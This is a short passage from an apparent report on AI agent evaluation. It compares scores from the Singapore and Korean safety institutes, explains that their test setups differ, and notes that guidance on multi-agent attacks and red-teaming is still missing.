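Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Singapore's score for the best model was almost five times Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their test setups and in the software around the models. A difference between a company's score for its agents and a published score could therefore come from the test setups. Comparing the old and new versions of a system in the same setup is safer.

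These exercises tested single agents, so they provide no baseline for attacks that pass from one agent to another. Official guidance has a similar gap. The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), excludes red-teaming and agent testing, and refers readers to other publications on agent testing. After the network met in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the network's next guidance would focus particularly on agents.
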